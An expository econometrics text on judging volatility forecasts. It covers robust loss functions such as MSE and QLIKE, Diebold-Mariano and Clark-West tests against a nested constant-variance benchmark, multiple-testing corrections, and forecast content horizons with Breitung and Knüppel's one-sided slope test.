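An analyst wants to know a forecast's loss against the conditional variance but has to measure it against a proxy. Patton calls a loss function robust if it ranks any two forecasts by expected loss in the same order whether the loss is measured against the conditional variance or against any conditionally unbiased proxy for it.

MSE is robust. With the proxy again split into the conditional variance and unpredictable noise, v_t = σ²_t + u_t,

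E[(v_t − h_t)²] = E[(σ²_t − h_t)²] + E[u²_t].

The noise adds the same amount to every forecast's loss and drops out of any comparison. QLIKE is robust for a simpler reason. The proxy enters log h_t + v_t/h_t only in proportion, and the forecast is fixed before the noise arrives, so the noise averages out:

E[log h_t + v_t/h_t] = E[log h_t + σ²_t/h_t].

Absolute error has no such property, because the effect of the noise on |v_t − h_t| depends on where the forecast lies.

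In 2006 Peter Hansen and Asger Lunde gave a general condition: a loss function is robust if its second derivative with respect to the proxy does not depend on the forecast. For squared error this derivative is always 2, and for QLIKE it is zero. Patton, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2011, found a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient. He also derived the whole family of robust losses whose rankings do not depend on the units of the returns. Each member has a shape parameter s, and its slope with respect to the forecast is

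−h^s_t·(v_t − h_t).

This gives half the squared error for s = 0 and QLIKE for s = −2. For any s, the slope averages zero when the forecast equals the conditional variance, so no other forecast has a lower expected loss.

Under a loss that is not robust, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is a multiple of the conditional variance. Patton and Sheppard list these multiples for prices that follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with constant volatility within the day:

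| Loss function | Squared return | 13 half-hourly returns | 78 five-minute returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (MSE) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QLIKE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared error of the logs | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Absolute error as a share of the forecast | 2.36 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Squared error as a share of the forecast | 3.00 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

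The forecast with the lowest average absolute error is the median of the outcomes, and the median of a squared normal return is 0.45 times the variance. For losses on logs, the log of the best forecast equals the average log of the squared return. That average is 1.27 below the log of the variance, so the multiple is e^−1.27, or 0.28. The multiple of 3.00 is the kurtosis of the normal distribution.

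These biases can make a worse forecast rank above a better one. Suppose that variance is always 1, shocks are normal and the proxy is the squared return. The correct constant forecast of 1 has a mean absolute error of 0.97, while a constant forecast of 0.45 has a mean absolute error of 0.86. An analyst who ranked forecasts by absolute error would choose 0.45 and understate the variance by more than half.

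Five-minute data shrink the multiples to between 0.98 and 1.03, but a good proxy does not make every loss function safe. Patton and Sheppard simulated three more realistic models of prices. In two of them, volatility moved smoothly during the day and the multiples hardly changed. In the third, volatility had a fast component that produced movements resembling jumps, and the multiples ranged from 0.35 to 6.70 even with five-minute returns. A better proxy cannot remove this bias entirely, because the variation during a day is itself unpredictable. If it is usually low and occasionally enormous, its median is far below its mean, even if the analyst measures it exactly.

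### What R² leaves out

Nour Meddahi showed that ranking forecasts by the R² of the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression is also robust, because the noise only increases Var(v), which is the same for all forecasts of the same outcome. The regression has to use variances, though. Hansen and Lunde showed that the R² from regressing the log of the proxy on the log of the forecast can rank forecasts wrongly.

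R² is also unaffected by a forecast's scale and bias, because the regression corrects both. Patton and Sheppard note that R² and MSE rank forecasts the same way if the forecasts are unbiased. "Unbiased" here has to mean calibrated, with a = 0 and b = 1, because a forecast with the right average but a slope of 0.4 can have both a higher R² and a higher MSE than another forecast.

### A forecast that is always twice the truth

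Suppose the true variance alternates between 0.5 on calm days and 2 on turbulent days, so its average is 1.25. One forecaster always predicts twice the true variance, another always predicts half of it, and a third always predicts 1.25. The table shows how all three score against the true variance.

| Forecast | Calm day | Turbulent day | Slope b | R² | MSE | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
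| Perfect | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Doubled | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.125 | 1.193 |
| Halved | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.531 | 1.307 |
| Constant | 1.25 | 1.25 | none | none | 0.5625 | 1.223 |

The doubled forecast is perfectly correlated with the variance, so it has the same R² as the perfect forecast. This is also true with a noisy proxy such as squared returns, where both have an R² of 0.117 if shocks are normal.

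The doubled forecast's MSE, however, is nearly four times the constant's. The forecast is off by 0.5 on calm days and by 2 on turbulent days, so the second squared error is sixteen times the first. Because the slope is exactly one half, the forecast's movements neither raise nor lower its MSE, and the whole gap of 1.5625 is squared bias. Measuring errors against squared returns would add 4.25 to both MSEs and leave the gap unchanged.

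The doubled forecast has a lower average QLIKE loss than the constant. QLIKE depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the outcome, so the doubled forecast has the same loss every day, log 2 − 0.5 = 0.193. The constant is 2.5 times the outcome on calm days and 0.625 times the outcome on turbulent days, which gives an average loss of 0.223.

The halved forecast produces the opposite disagreement, with a lower MSE than the constant but a higher QLIKE, because the QLIKE loss is 0.307 for a forecast of half the true variance and only 0.193 for a forecast of double. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (2026), which compares models for eight stock markets, reports QLIKE alongside squared error partly because of this heavier penalty for underprediction.

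QLIKE and MSE suit different users, so neither result is wrong. A bank that sets aside capital against losses is in more danger from a forecast of half the true variance than from one of double, so QLIKE suits it better. MSE suits a user whose costs grow with the square of the error in variance, in either direction. All four forecasts are simple multiples or averages, and anyone who noticed that one was always double the true variance could halve it and have a perfect forecast, which is what its R² of 1 indicates.

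The two comparisons also need very different sample sizes. With squared returns as the proxy, the Diebold-Mariano statistic would average 1.96 after about 200 days for squared error, but only after more than 5,000 days for QLIKE, because the gap of 0.03 is small compared with the noise.

### Choosing between the robust losses

All robust losses rank a perfect forecast first, but they may rank two imperfect forecasts differently. Reschenhofer, Stark and Mangat (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, use this to challenge the common practice of considering only robust losses. Their objection shows that robustness alone is not enough to choose a loss, but it does not make absolute error any safer, because with a noisy proxy absolute error can rank a wrong forecast above a perfect one.

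Patton and Sheppard compared the power of Diebold-Mariano tests using different loss functions from Patton's family. One simulated forecast was the true GARCH variance multiplied by a small random error with a standard deviation of 6%. The other had a similar error and the wrong persistence. QLIKE had the highest power in three of the four settings they plotted, and power fell as s moved away from −2. When the forecasts were equally accurate, a nominal 5% test rejected 5% to 7% of the time with QLIKE, 4% to 6% with MSE and 2% to 3% with s = 2.

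Extreme returns are the likely reason. With squared returns as the proxy, a Diebold-Mariano test based on MSE requires returns to have slightly more than eight finite moments. The shocks that Lazar and Zhang fitted to the S&P 500, with 7.2 degrees of freedom, have too few. The simulations used normal shocks, so the disadvantage of MSE is probably larger in practice.

QLIKE requires weaker moment conditions, but a constant benchmark removes part of this advantage. For a GARCH forecast, v_t/h_t stays moderate in a crisis because h_t rises too. For the constant, v_t/c rises with the squared return, so the loss difference has a finite variance only if returns have a finite fourth moment. Lazar and Zhang's estimated GARCH model narrowly fails even this condition.

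QLIKE is undefined for a forecast of zero or less, which a linear regression for the variance can produce, and a forecast close to zero can dominate the average loss. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* therefore sets a small minimum for both the forecast and the outcome.

### When the constant is a special case of its rival

The constant-variance benchmark is nested in GARCH(1,1). If variance is constant, GARCH with its true parameter values produces the same forecast as the benchmark, so every loss difference is zero and the variance of the differences is also zero. The test requires this variance to be positive, so the usual normal distribution no longer applies to the test statistic.

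The forecaster has to estimate the GARCH parameters, so the forecast varies a little even when the true variance is constant. Clark and West (2007), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, pointed out that the larger model should then have the higher MSE. If h_t is unrelated to the outcome, its expected MSE exceeds that of the constant forecast c by the average of (h_t − c)². A test that assumes the two expected MSEs are equal therefore favours the constant.

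Even small movements in the forecast have a large effect. Suppose that variance is always 1, shocks are normal, and an estimated forecast typically strays from 1 by 0.1. Over 1,000 days of squared returns, the Diebold-Mariano statistic is centred on −1.1 instead of zero. A one-sided 5% test of whether the forecast is better than the benchmark, which rejects above 1.645, would reject only about 0.3% of the time. The test will also miss many forecasts that contain real information.

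Clark and West add the expected cost of the noise back to the difference:

f_t = (v_t − c)² − [(v_t − h_t)² − (h_t − c)²].

The analyst then tests whether the average of f_t is greater than zero, using the same kind of standard error as before and a critical value of 1.645. Clark and West found that the normal distribution is an approximation here and that the test rejects slightly less often than its nominal rate. *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026) compares nested models with this formula and separately reports how much each improves on the average of all earlier data.

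Multiplying out the squares gives

f_t = 2(v_t − c)(h_t − c).

If c is the average of the outcomes, the mean of f_t is 2·Cov(v, h), which equals 2b·Var(h). So against a constant variance, the Clark-West test is almost the same as a one-sided test for zero slope. The next table gives both statistics for each slope in the earlier 1,000-day example, where the forecast is unbiased.

| Slope b | MSE of the constant minus MSE of the forecast | Diebold-Mariano statistic | Clark-West statistic |
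|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.45 | −8.4 | −4.0 |
| 0 | −0.25 | −4.9 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 5.1 | 9.5 |

For a forecast that is unbiased on average, the Diebold-Mariano test with squared error checks whether the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope b is above or below one half, and the Clark-West test checks whether b is above zero. At a slope of 0.4, the Clark-West test therefore favours the volatility forecast, as the zero-slope test did, even though that forecast has a higher MSE than the constant-variance benchmark.

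A regression of the outcome on both forecasts brings the tests together. Patton and Sheppard describe it as a test of encompassing, meaning that one forecast contains all the useful information in the other:

v_t = θ₁·c + θ₂·h_t + e_t.

Because c is constant, θ₁·c is an intercept, and this is the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression. The hypothesis that the forecast encompasses the constant (θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1) is the calibration hypothesis. The hypothesis that the constant encompasses the forecast (θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0) requires that the slope is zero and that c equals the mean of the variable being forecast.

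Clark and West's test and the unadjusted test often give different results on actual volatility data. Paye (2012), in *'Déjà vol'*, a later version of the 2008 working paper, applied both to monthly and quarterly forecasts of S&P 500 volatility. The benchmark used only past volatility, and the larger models added variables such as credit spreads. The Clark-West test gave evidence that volatility depends on several of these variables, but none of them on its own improved accuracy significantly by the unadjusted test. A model with every variable was sometimes significantly less accurate than the benchmark, yet the Clark-West test usually rejected the benchmark, because the larger model forecast better than it would have if all the added variables were useless. Paye concludes that the Clark-West test is suited to deciding whether volatility depends on a variable, and the unadjusted test to deciding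 which forecast to use.

Diebold objects to using forecast comparisons to test whether variance is constant. Splitting the sample to make forecasts throws away data, whereas Engle's test uses the whole sample. In the simplest nested case, a linear model with normal errors, the ordinary F-test on the full sample is the most powerful test available. Diebold thinks out-of-sample comparisons are useful for learning how forecasts performed in particular periods.

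Some researchers have tried to avoid the zero variance. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) calculates the two models' losses over periods that only partly overlap, so the losses no longer cancel exactly when the models are the same. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) combines a related approach with a version of Clark and West's adjustment.

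Estimation noise also matters to an analyst who sees only the published forecasts and does not know how the forecaster estimated them. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, average the loss differences over many short windows and use the largest average as their statistic. In a short enough window the estimation noise becomes negligible, so the analyst does not need to know the model. The method also detects short periods when one forecast is better. In American survey data, professional forecasters beat simple statistical forecasts mainly during recessions. The proofs cover squared and absolute errors but not QLIKE. The statistic divides by the variability of the loss differences at the true parameters, and that variability is zero when the true variance is constant and the rival forecast is GARCH.

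### Extending the adjustment to volatility losses

Clark and West worked with squared errors in forecasts of a mean. Lee, Seregina and Xu (2023), in *Elicitability and Encompassing for Volatility Forecasts by Bregman Functions*, extended the idea to variance forecasts and a loss that reduces to QLIKE when the mean return is zero. They combine the forecasts of the small and the large model, h₁ and h₂, into (1 − λ)h₁ + λh₂, and test whether the best weight λ is zero. With a zero mean, the test checks whether

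(v_t − h₁)(h₂ − h₁)/h₁²

averages zero. If h₁ is a fixed constant, dividing by its square makes no difference to a t-statistic, and this is Clark and West's test again, apart from its sign. Against constant variance, then, switching from squared error to QLIKE changes the Diebold-Mariano test but leaves the adjusted test as it was. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), which uses QLIKE as its main criterion for volatility forecasts, accordingly warns that a favourable Clark-West result does not by itself establish an improvement in QLIKE.

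Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which the small model was GARCH(1,1) and the large model added one more variable. When the variable was irrelevant, the Diebold-Mariano test rejected between 0% and 1.2% of the time at a nominal 5%, and their own test between 4.6% and 6.2%. When the variable mattered slightly, the gap in power was wide:

| Observations for estimation | Forecasts | Diebold-Mariano | Lee and colleagues' test |
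|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 240 | 2% | 20% |
| 120 | 1,200 | 0.4% | 74% |
| 480 | 240 | 12% | 27% |
| 480 | 1,200 | 32% | 92% |

With only 120 observations for estimation, more forecasts made the Diebold-Mariano test less likely to detect the variable. The parameter estimates were so imprecise that the larger model's forecasts were probably worse than the small model's, and the additional forecasts made this clearer.

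They then tested whether four financial and economic variables help to forecast the volatility of American share returns, using monthly data from 1926 to 2018. Their test was significant for inflation and for the return on long-term bonds however they split the sample. When they used three quarters of the data for estimation, the p-value for bond returns was 0.018, but the best weight on the larger model was −8.0 and that model had the higher average loss. Adding bond returns had therefore moved the forecasts in the wrong direction. The test is two-sided, so this result counted as predictive ability, as it would have in the zero-slope F-test.

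### 330 models against two benchmarks

If an analyst separately tests 330 models against a benchmark at the 5% level and none is truly better, about 16 will look significantly better by luck. Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, tests whether the best model beats the benchmark by more than chance would explain, given the number of models compared. However, adding very poor models makes it harder to reject the benchmark. Hansen's test for superior predictive ability reduces the influence of poor models, which gives it more power.

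Hansen and Lunde used both tests in 2005 to check whether any model beats a GARCH(1,1). They built 330 models by combining 55 variance equations with three treatments of the mean return and two distributions for the shocks. They estimated each model on daily returns of the Deutschmark against the dollar and of IBM shares, then scored its one-day forecasts over about a year of later data with several loss functions, using realised variance as the proxy. The benchmarks were GARCH(1,1) and ARCH(1), which is Engle's model with a single lag.

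For the exchange rate, they found no evidence that any model outperformed GARCH(1,1). For IBM, GARCH(1,1) was clearly inferior to models in which volatility rises more after price falls than after price gains. The reality check had too little power to distinguish good models from bad ones in these data.

A single year is a short test, particularly for comparing similar GARCH models, so the exchange rate result does not show that GARCH(1,1) is the best model. Because neither benchmark was a constant variance, the study is relevant to choosing a model once an analyst has reason to believe that volatility is predictable.

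Poor forecasts can also distort a different correction for multiple tests, which limits the expected share of rejections that are false instead of testing the best model. *Information Flow and Market Risk* applies this correction to 792 p-values at a time. One of its models produced nearly constant forecasts that were clearly worse than the benchmark, and the resulting tiny p-values can loosen the threshold for the other models. Adding such a model to White's reality check would have made it harder for the others to pass.

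## 2002 to 2021: Testing how far ahead a forecast beats the mean

Hansen and Lunde judged their 330 models on next-day forecasts, but pricing a one-month option requires forecasts further ahead. As the horizon grows, a volatility forecast gets closer to the constant-variance benchmark, until no test can tell the two apart. In the early 2000s econometricians began to measure the horizon at which this happens for exchange rates and share prices. In 2018 two of them showed that, for a forecast without systematic errors, a one-sided test of the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope can be used to find that horizon.

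### How a GARCH forecast returns to the mean

Write h(k) for today's forecast of the variance k days ahead. GARCH(1,1) gives h(1) directly from today's return and variance. For the day after, the model needs tomorrow's squared return, which nobody has seen yet. Its expected value is tomorrow's variance, so the forecaster puts h(1) in its place:

h(2) = ω + α·h(1) + β·h(1) = ω + (α + β)·h(1).

The long-run variance V satisfies V = ω + (α + β)·V. Subtracting this equation from the one above shows that h(2) − V is α + β times h(1) − V. Repeating the step, as in *Forecasting Conditional Volatility from ARCH Models*, gives

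h(k) − V = (α + β)^(k−1)·[h(1) − V].

With α + β = 0.95, the forecast for ten days ahead is 63% (0.95⁹) as far from the long-run variance as the forecast for tomorrow, and the forecast for thirty days ahead is 23% (0.95²⁹) as far. In the worked example, where the long-run variance is 1, a 3% fall raised the forecast for tomorrow to 1.80. The same model forecasts 1.50 for ten days ahead and 1.18 for thirty.

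How quickly the forecast returns to the mean depends heavily on α + β. The table uses Andersen and Bollerslev's estimates for the two exchange rates, Lazar and Zhang's for the S&P 500, and one for Toronto shares from Galbraith and Kisinbay's *Information Content of Volatility Forecasts at Medium-term Horizons* (2002).

| Series | α + β | Distance left, 10 days ahead | Distance left, 30 days ahead |
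|---|---|---|---|
| Yen against the dollar | 0.948 | 62% | 21% |
| Worked example | 0.950 | 63% | 23% |
| Deutschmark against the dollar | 0.966 | 73% | 37% |
| Toronto 35 share index | 0.970 | 76% | 41% |
| S&P 500, 2000 to 2010 | 0.9975 | 98% | 93% |

The S&P 500 forecast would hardly move towards the mean in a month. The persistence estimate may be so close to 1 partly because of the 2008 crisis, since a model with a single long-run variance can only fit a lasting change in the level of variance as a very persistent shock.

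As the horizon grows, the gain in MSE shrinks faster than the forecast's distance from the mean. A calibrated forecast beats the mean by Var(h), which scales with the square of that distance. With α + β = 0.95, the distance thirty days ahead is 0.23 times the distance for tomorrow, so even a forecast made with the true parameters has only a twentieth of the gain. The forecast never quite reaches the mean, but errors in the estimated parameters soon outweigh the remaining gain.

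Everything above concerns the variance of a single day. The price of a thirty-day option depends on the average variance over all thirty days. The forecast of that average is still 52% as far from the long-run mean as tomorrow's forecast, because it includes the early days, whose forecasts have reverted less. For a ten-day average the figure is 80%. Li and Zakamulin (2020), in *The term structure of volatility predictability*, plot separate accuracy curves for what they call spot and forward volatility.

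### Forecast content

The econometrician John Galbraith proposed a measure of what remains at each horizon. In *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, the forecast content at horizon s is the proportionate cut in MSE that the forecast achieves against the unconditional mean:

C(s) = 1 − (MSE of the forecast s periods ahead)/(MSE of the unconditional mean).

A content of 0.30 means that the forecast's MSE is 30% below the mean's. The content horizon is the horizon beyond which the forecast adds nothing to the mean. The content can be negative because, far enough ahead, error in estimating the model raises the MSE more than the remaining information lowers it.

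Forecast content differs from the R² of the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression because it is calculated from the forecast as issued, without adjusting it by the regression's intercept and slope. The two are equal if the forecast is calibrated and the benchmark is the mean of the evaluation sample. In the example of 1,000 days with a slope of 0.4, R² is 0.016, but forecast content is 1 − 2.55/2.50 = −0.02.

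### Toronto, the mark and the yen

Galbraith and Turgut Kisinbay applied the measure to daily variances up to thirty trading days ahead. Their data were an index of 35 large companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange and the dollar exchange rates of the mark and the yen. They used realised variance as the proxy, and for the Toronto index they added the squared overnight return so that the proxy covered the whole day.

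The benchmark was the sample variance of past daily returns, which they updated every day, so a forecaster could have used it at the time. They compared it with GARCH(1,1), estimated on daily returns and re-estimated as new data arrived, and with an autoregression, which predicts realised variance from its own past values and so uses intraday prices that GARCH does not. Their intraday data for Toronto covered only the 252 trading days of 1998, too few to estimate an autoregression. The currency data ran from 1987 to 1998. They used the first two years for the initial estimates, which left more than 2,300 days for judging the forecasts.

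The table gives the forecast content measured with five-minute returns, with standard errors in brackets.

| Days ahead | Toronto, GARCH | Mark, GARCH | Mark, autoregression | Yen, GARCH | Yen, autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 (0.12) | 0.26 (0.02) | 0.39 (0.03) | 0.25 (0.03) | 0.32 (0.03) |
| 5 | 0.20 (0.08) | 0.15 (0.02) | 0.20 (0.02) | 0.11 (0.02) | 0.15 (0.02) |
| 20 | 0.08 (0.06) | 0.07 (0.01) | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.02 (0.01) |
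| 30 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.001 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.01) | −0.004 (0.01) |

For Toronto, the GARCH forecast beat the sample variance significantly up to about sixteen days ahead. For the currencies, it still reduced the MSE at thirty days, by 5% for the mark and 2% for the yen. The autoregression did better than GARCH for the first ten to fifteen days but no longer beat the sample variance at thirty. Galbraith and Kisinbay concluded that either method has some forecasting power for about thirty trading days. Their figures support this for GARCH on the two currencies, but for the autoregression only up to about twenty days.

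Diebold-Mariano tests comparing the two methods gave clear results only for the mark, where the autoregression was significantly better at the 10% level up to ten days ahead. For the yen, only the two-day horizon was significant at the 5% level. The yen comparison also favours the autoregression because Galbraith and Kisinbay ended that sample in May 1998 to leave out the extreme movements around the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management that autumn. They acknowledge that such movements hurt the autoregression more.

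The results depended on the volatility proxy as much as on the method. When the proxy was squared daily returns, the same forecasts showed no significant content for any of the three series. For Toronto, one-minute returns also gave very weak results, which Galbraith and Kisinbay attribute to noise from the mechanics of trading.

These figures can be used to check the GARCH model itself. If the model is right and its forecasts are calibrated, the content should shrink by a factor of (α + β)² a day. For the mark, a content of 0.26 at one day implies 0.20 at five days, 0.07 at twenty and 0.035 at thirty, against measured values of 0.15, 0.07 and 0.05. For the yen, the model implies 0.16, 0.03 and 0.01 at the same horizons, against measured values of 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. In both currencies the content fell faster than the model implies in the first week and more slowly afterwards, although the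 differences at thirty days are within sampling error.

GARCH(1,1) cannot reproduce this pattern because it has only one rate of decay, but the FIGARCH variant can, because it lets the effect of a shock fade quickly at first and then very slowly. The published paper, *Content horizons for conditional variance forecasts* (2005), added FIGARCH forecasts for the two currencies and again found evidence of positive content at thirty days for several types of forecast.

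The standard errors are least reliable near the content horizon, where the forecast and the benchmark almost coincide. A proper test of whether the forecast has any content left must therefore account for nested forecasts.

### Comparing the forecast's error with the variance of the target

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, developed such tests. For a given horizon, their null hypothesis is that the forecast is uninformative, meaning that its expected squared error is at least as large as the variance of the target:

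E(v_t − h_t)² ≥ Var(v_t).

The analyst tests one period ahead, then two, and so on, and stops at the first horizon where the test does not reject. The previous horizon is the estimated limit of the forecast. The tests use only the forecasts and the outcomes, so they also work for survey forecasts and others from unknown models.

A natural statistic is the Diebold-Mariano statistic, with the mean of the evaluation sample as the rival. Breitung and Knüppel define the loss difference as

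δ_t = (v_t − h_t)² − (v_t − v̄)²,

which is positive when the forecast does worse than the mean. Suppose that the forecast is uninformative and that its parameters come from a very long earlier sample. The forecast then equals the true mean μ in every period. Write u_t = v_t − μ and ū for the average of the u_t, so that v̄ = μ + ū. The loss difference becomes

δ_t = u²_t − (u_t − ū)² = ū·(2u_t − ū).

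The average of δ_t is ū², which is never negative. Its standard error is about 2|ū|·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of u_t, adjusted for any correlation over time. Dividing the average by its standard error gives

ū²/(2|ū|·s/√n) = ½·√n·|ū|/s.

In a large sample, √n·ū/s follows a standard normal distribution, so the statistic converges to |z|/2, where z is a standard normal variable.

An ordinary one-sided test rejects if the statistic is below −1.645, so in a large sample it never rejects a true null hypothesis. It also misses many forecasts that contain information, because the benchmark is calculated using data that were not yet available when the forecasts were made.

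Breitung and Knüppel offer two corrections. One doubles the statistic and rejects if the result is below 0.063, because the absolute value of a standard normal variable is below 0.063 only 5% of the time. The other divides the sum of the δ_t by s² and rejects if the result is below 0.0039, the 5% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Both rules can classify a forecast as informative even if its MSE is very slightly above the sample variance, since a useless forecast's MSE would usually be further above it.

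Small estimation errors distort the tests because the critical values are so close to zero. With 50 forecasts from a model first estimated on 200 observations, the corrected tests rejected a true null 11% or 12% of the time instead of 5%. The rate came close to 5% only when the estimation sample reached several hundred thousand observations.

### The one-sided slope test

A second test avoids most of this distortion. Breitung and Knüppel call a forecast rational if its errors are uncorrelated with the forecast, a property Mincer and Zarnowitz called efficiency. If the forecast is also unbiased, its mean squared error is lower than the mean's by Var(h), the variance of the forecast. It is therefore uninformative only if it is constant, which is also the only case in which its covariance with the outcome is zero.

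The hypothesis about MSE therefore becomes a hypothesis about covariance, and the analyst can test b = 0 against b > 0 in the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, leaving the intercept a unrestricted. The test is one-sided because a forecast that moves in the opposite direction to the outcome cannot beat the mean without recalibration. The errors of successive forecasts overlap when the horizon is longer than one period, so Breitung and Knüppel use Newey-West standard errors.

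The link with the Diebold-Mariano statistic shows in the sum of the loss differences:

Σδ_t = Σ(h_t − v̄)² − 2·Σ(v_t − v̄)(h_t − v̄).

The first sum is never negative, so it can only make the forecast look worse. Any evidence for the forecast comes from the second sum, which measures how much the forecast and the outcome move together, and the slope test uses only this sum. Breitung and Knüppel also show that the corrected Diebold-Mariano test amounts to a likelihood-ratio test of zero slope against the alternative a = 0 and b = 1. The slope test allows any positive slope under its alternative, which is why a bias in the forecast does not affect it.

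### A regressor that hardly moves

An uninformative forecast is nearly constant, so under the null hypothesis least squares can't separate its effect from the intercept's. This near-collinearity makes the estimated slope erratic.

The problem occurs in the European Central Bank's inflation projections, which Conrad, Enders and Müller (2025) studied in *Inflation Forecast Targeting Revisited*. Between 2001 and 2021, the standard deviation of inflation was 0.96 percentage points, while that of the projections for eight quarters ahead was 0.20.

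Breitung and Knüppel's solution relies on the t-statistic, which does not depend on the scale of the regressor. If the forecast moves a tenth as much, the estimated slope and its standard error both become ten times as large. Under the null hypothesis, the movements that remain come from errors in the estimated parameters. These movements are approximately

h_t − h̄ ≈ (θ̂ − θ)·(D_t − D̄),

where θ̂ − θ is the error in the estimated parameter and D_t measures how much the forecast for period t changes when the parameter changes. For a forecast of the form a + b·x_t with an unnecessary predictor x_t, D_t is simply x_t. The estimation error is tiny, but it is the same for all periods, so it cancels out of the t-statistic. The test is equivalent to one with D_t as the regressor, which varies normally.

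This requires an estimation sample much longer than the evaluation sample, so that re-estimating the parameters changes them little. Under these conditions, the t-statistic has a standard normal distribution in large samples.

GARCH(1,1) does not quite fit this argument, because the data cannot determine β if α is zero. A similar argument still works for a one-day forecast whose parameters are estimated once, beforehand. Apart from a constant, that forecast is α times a weighted sum of past squared returns, so α affects only the scale. If the estimate of α is exactly zero, as can happen when the model rules out negative values, the forecast is constant and the regression slope cannot be tested.

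### How well the tests detect information

Breitung and Knüppel simulated several cases 10,000 times each. The first imitates changes in quarterly US inflation, which in this model are predictable only one quarter ahead. The forecaster starts with 100 observations, predicts from the latest value alone, and re-estimates each quarter. The R² one quarter ahead is only 0.07. The table shows how often each test rejected at a nominal 5% level, and rejections at two quarters are false.

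| Test | One quarter, 50 forecasts | Two quarters, 50 forecasts | One quarter, 100 forecasts | Two quarters, 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Diebold-Mariano | 12% | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| Corrected Diebold-Mariano (chi-squared) | 71% | 13% | 83% | 9% |
| One-sided slope test | 61% | 4% | 81% | 3% |

With 50 forecasts, the slope test detected the information five times as often as the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test. The corrected Diebold-Mariano test detected it even more often, but partly because it rejects too often. In another case, with stronger predictability, the corrected test wrongly rejected 14% to 19% of the time at horizons with no information, compared with 3% to 5% for the slope test. The slope test found the correct limit in about 95% of those simulations.

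The slope test usually rejects a true null hypothesis too rarely. The rejection rate was only 2.4% with 200 observations for estimation and 50 forecasts, and 1.2% with 50 observations for estimation and 200 forecasts.

When predictability is weak, the power of both the slope test and the corrected Diebold-Mariano test depends only on λ = √[n·R²/(1 − R²)], the centre of the slope's t-statistic used earlier to calculate sample sizes. At λ = 2, or about 100 forecasts with an R² of 0.04, the slope test has a power of 64% and the Diebold-Mariano test 77%. Both tests have the correct size in this calculation, so the Diebold-Mariano test's advantage is real, but it disappears as λ grows. Once n·R² reaches 10, both tests have a power of at least 93%. In the simulations with 100 forecasts and an R² of 0.04, power was lower, at 51% and 62%, because the forecaster had to estimate the parameters from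 a short sample.

The same formula shows how hard it is to detect information in long-horizon volatility forecasts. The next table applies it to a perfect GARCH(1,1) forecast with α = 0.10 and β = 0.85, using squared returns as the outcome. A one-sided 5% test needs a λ² of about 8.6 for 90% power.

| Days ahead | R² | Days of data for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 85 |
| 10 | 3.7% | 225 |
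| 30 | 0.47% | 1,800 |
| 60 | 0.02% | 39,000 |

The last figure is about 155 years of trading. All four figures are minimums, as the one-day-ahead figures were. At long horizons this is also because the errors of thirty-day-ahead forecasts made on consecutive days share 29 days of surprises. An estimated limit of thirty days for a GARCH forecast therefore depends on the length of the sample as well as on the market. Using realised variance shortens the sample needed, but the errors still share those surprises.

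Breitung and Knüppel's simulations include a case of this kind, a model of American output growth in which each quarter's growth is related to the previous quarter's. Growth becomes less predictable with each quarter ahead, but its predictability never reaches zero. With 100 forecasts, both tests most often put the limit at one quarter. Breitung and Knüppel acknowledge that their estimate of the limit may be too low if predictive power is weak or the evaluation sample is small.

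### Two to four quarters, for the economy

Breitung and Knüppel tested macroeconomic forecasts for the seven largest advanced economies and the euro area, using the averages from Consensus Economics' surveys of professional forecasters. The data covered at most 79 quarters from 1996 to 2016 and forecasts up to six quarters ahead.

For quarterly output growth, the median limit across countries was two quarters by the slope test and one and a half by the corrected Diebold-Mariano test. For consumer price inflation over the past year, both tests gave three quarters. A year-on-year rate combines several quarters, some of which the forecaster already knows, and in most countries the forecasts were informative no further ahead than this knowledge alone would explain. *Forecast content and content horizons for some important macroeconomic time series* (Galbraith and Tkacz, 2007) found the same effect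 in output. According to Breitung and Knüppel, that paper's forecasts of quarterly growth were barely informative beyond one quarter, but its forecasts of year-on-year growth remained informative for about four.

The tests differed most for growth in private consumption, with a median limit of three quarters by the slope test and half a quarter by the corrected Diebold-Mariano test. Breitung and Knüppel suggest that biased forecasts explain the difference. Bias raises the MSE but leaves the slope unchanged, so the slope test can detect information in a forecast that has a larger MSE than the mean.

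None of these horizons applies to volatility, although the tests can in principle be used there, since Breitung and Knüppel say that their assumptions of a linear process with constant variance are convenient but not essential. But their theory requires the target to have slightly more than two finite moments. If the target is a squared return, the return needs slightly more than four, and returns in the GARCH model that Lazar and Zhang fitted to the S&P 500 do not have that many.

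### Where the slope test and the MSE part ways

The slope test is a valid test of whether a forecast has a lower MSE than the mean only if the forecast is rational. A badly scaled forecast, such as the earlier one with a slope of 0.4, can pass the test and still have a higher MSE than the mean.

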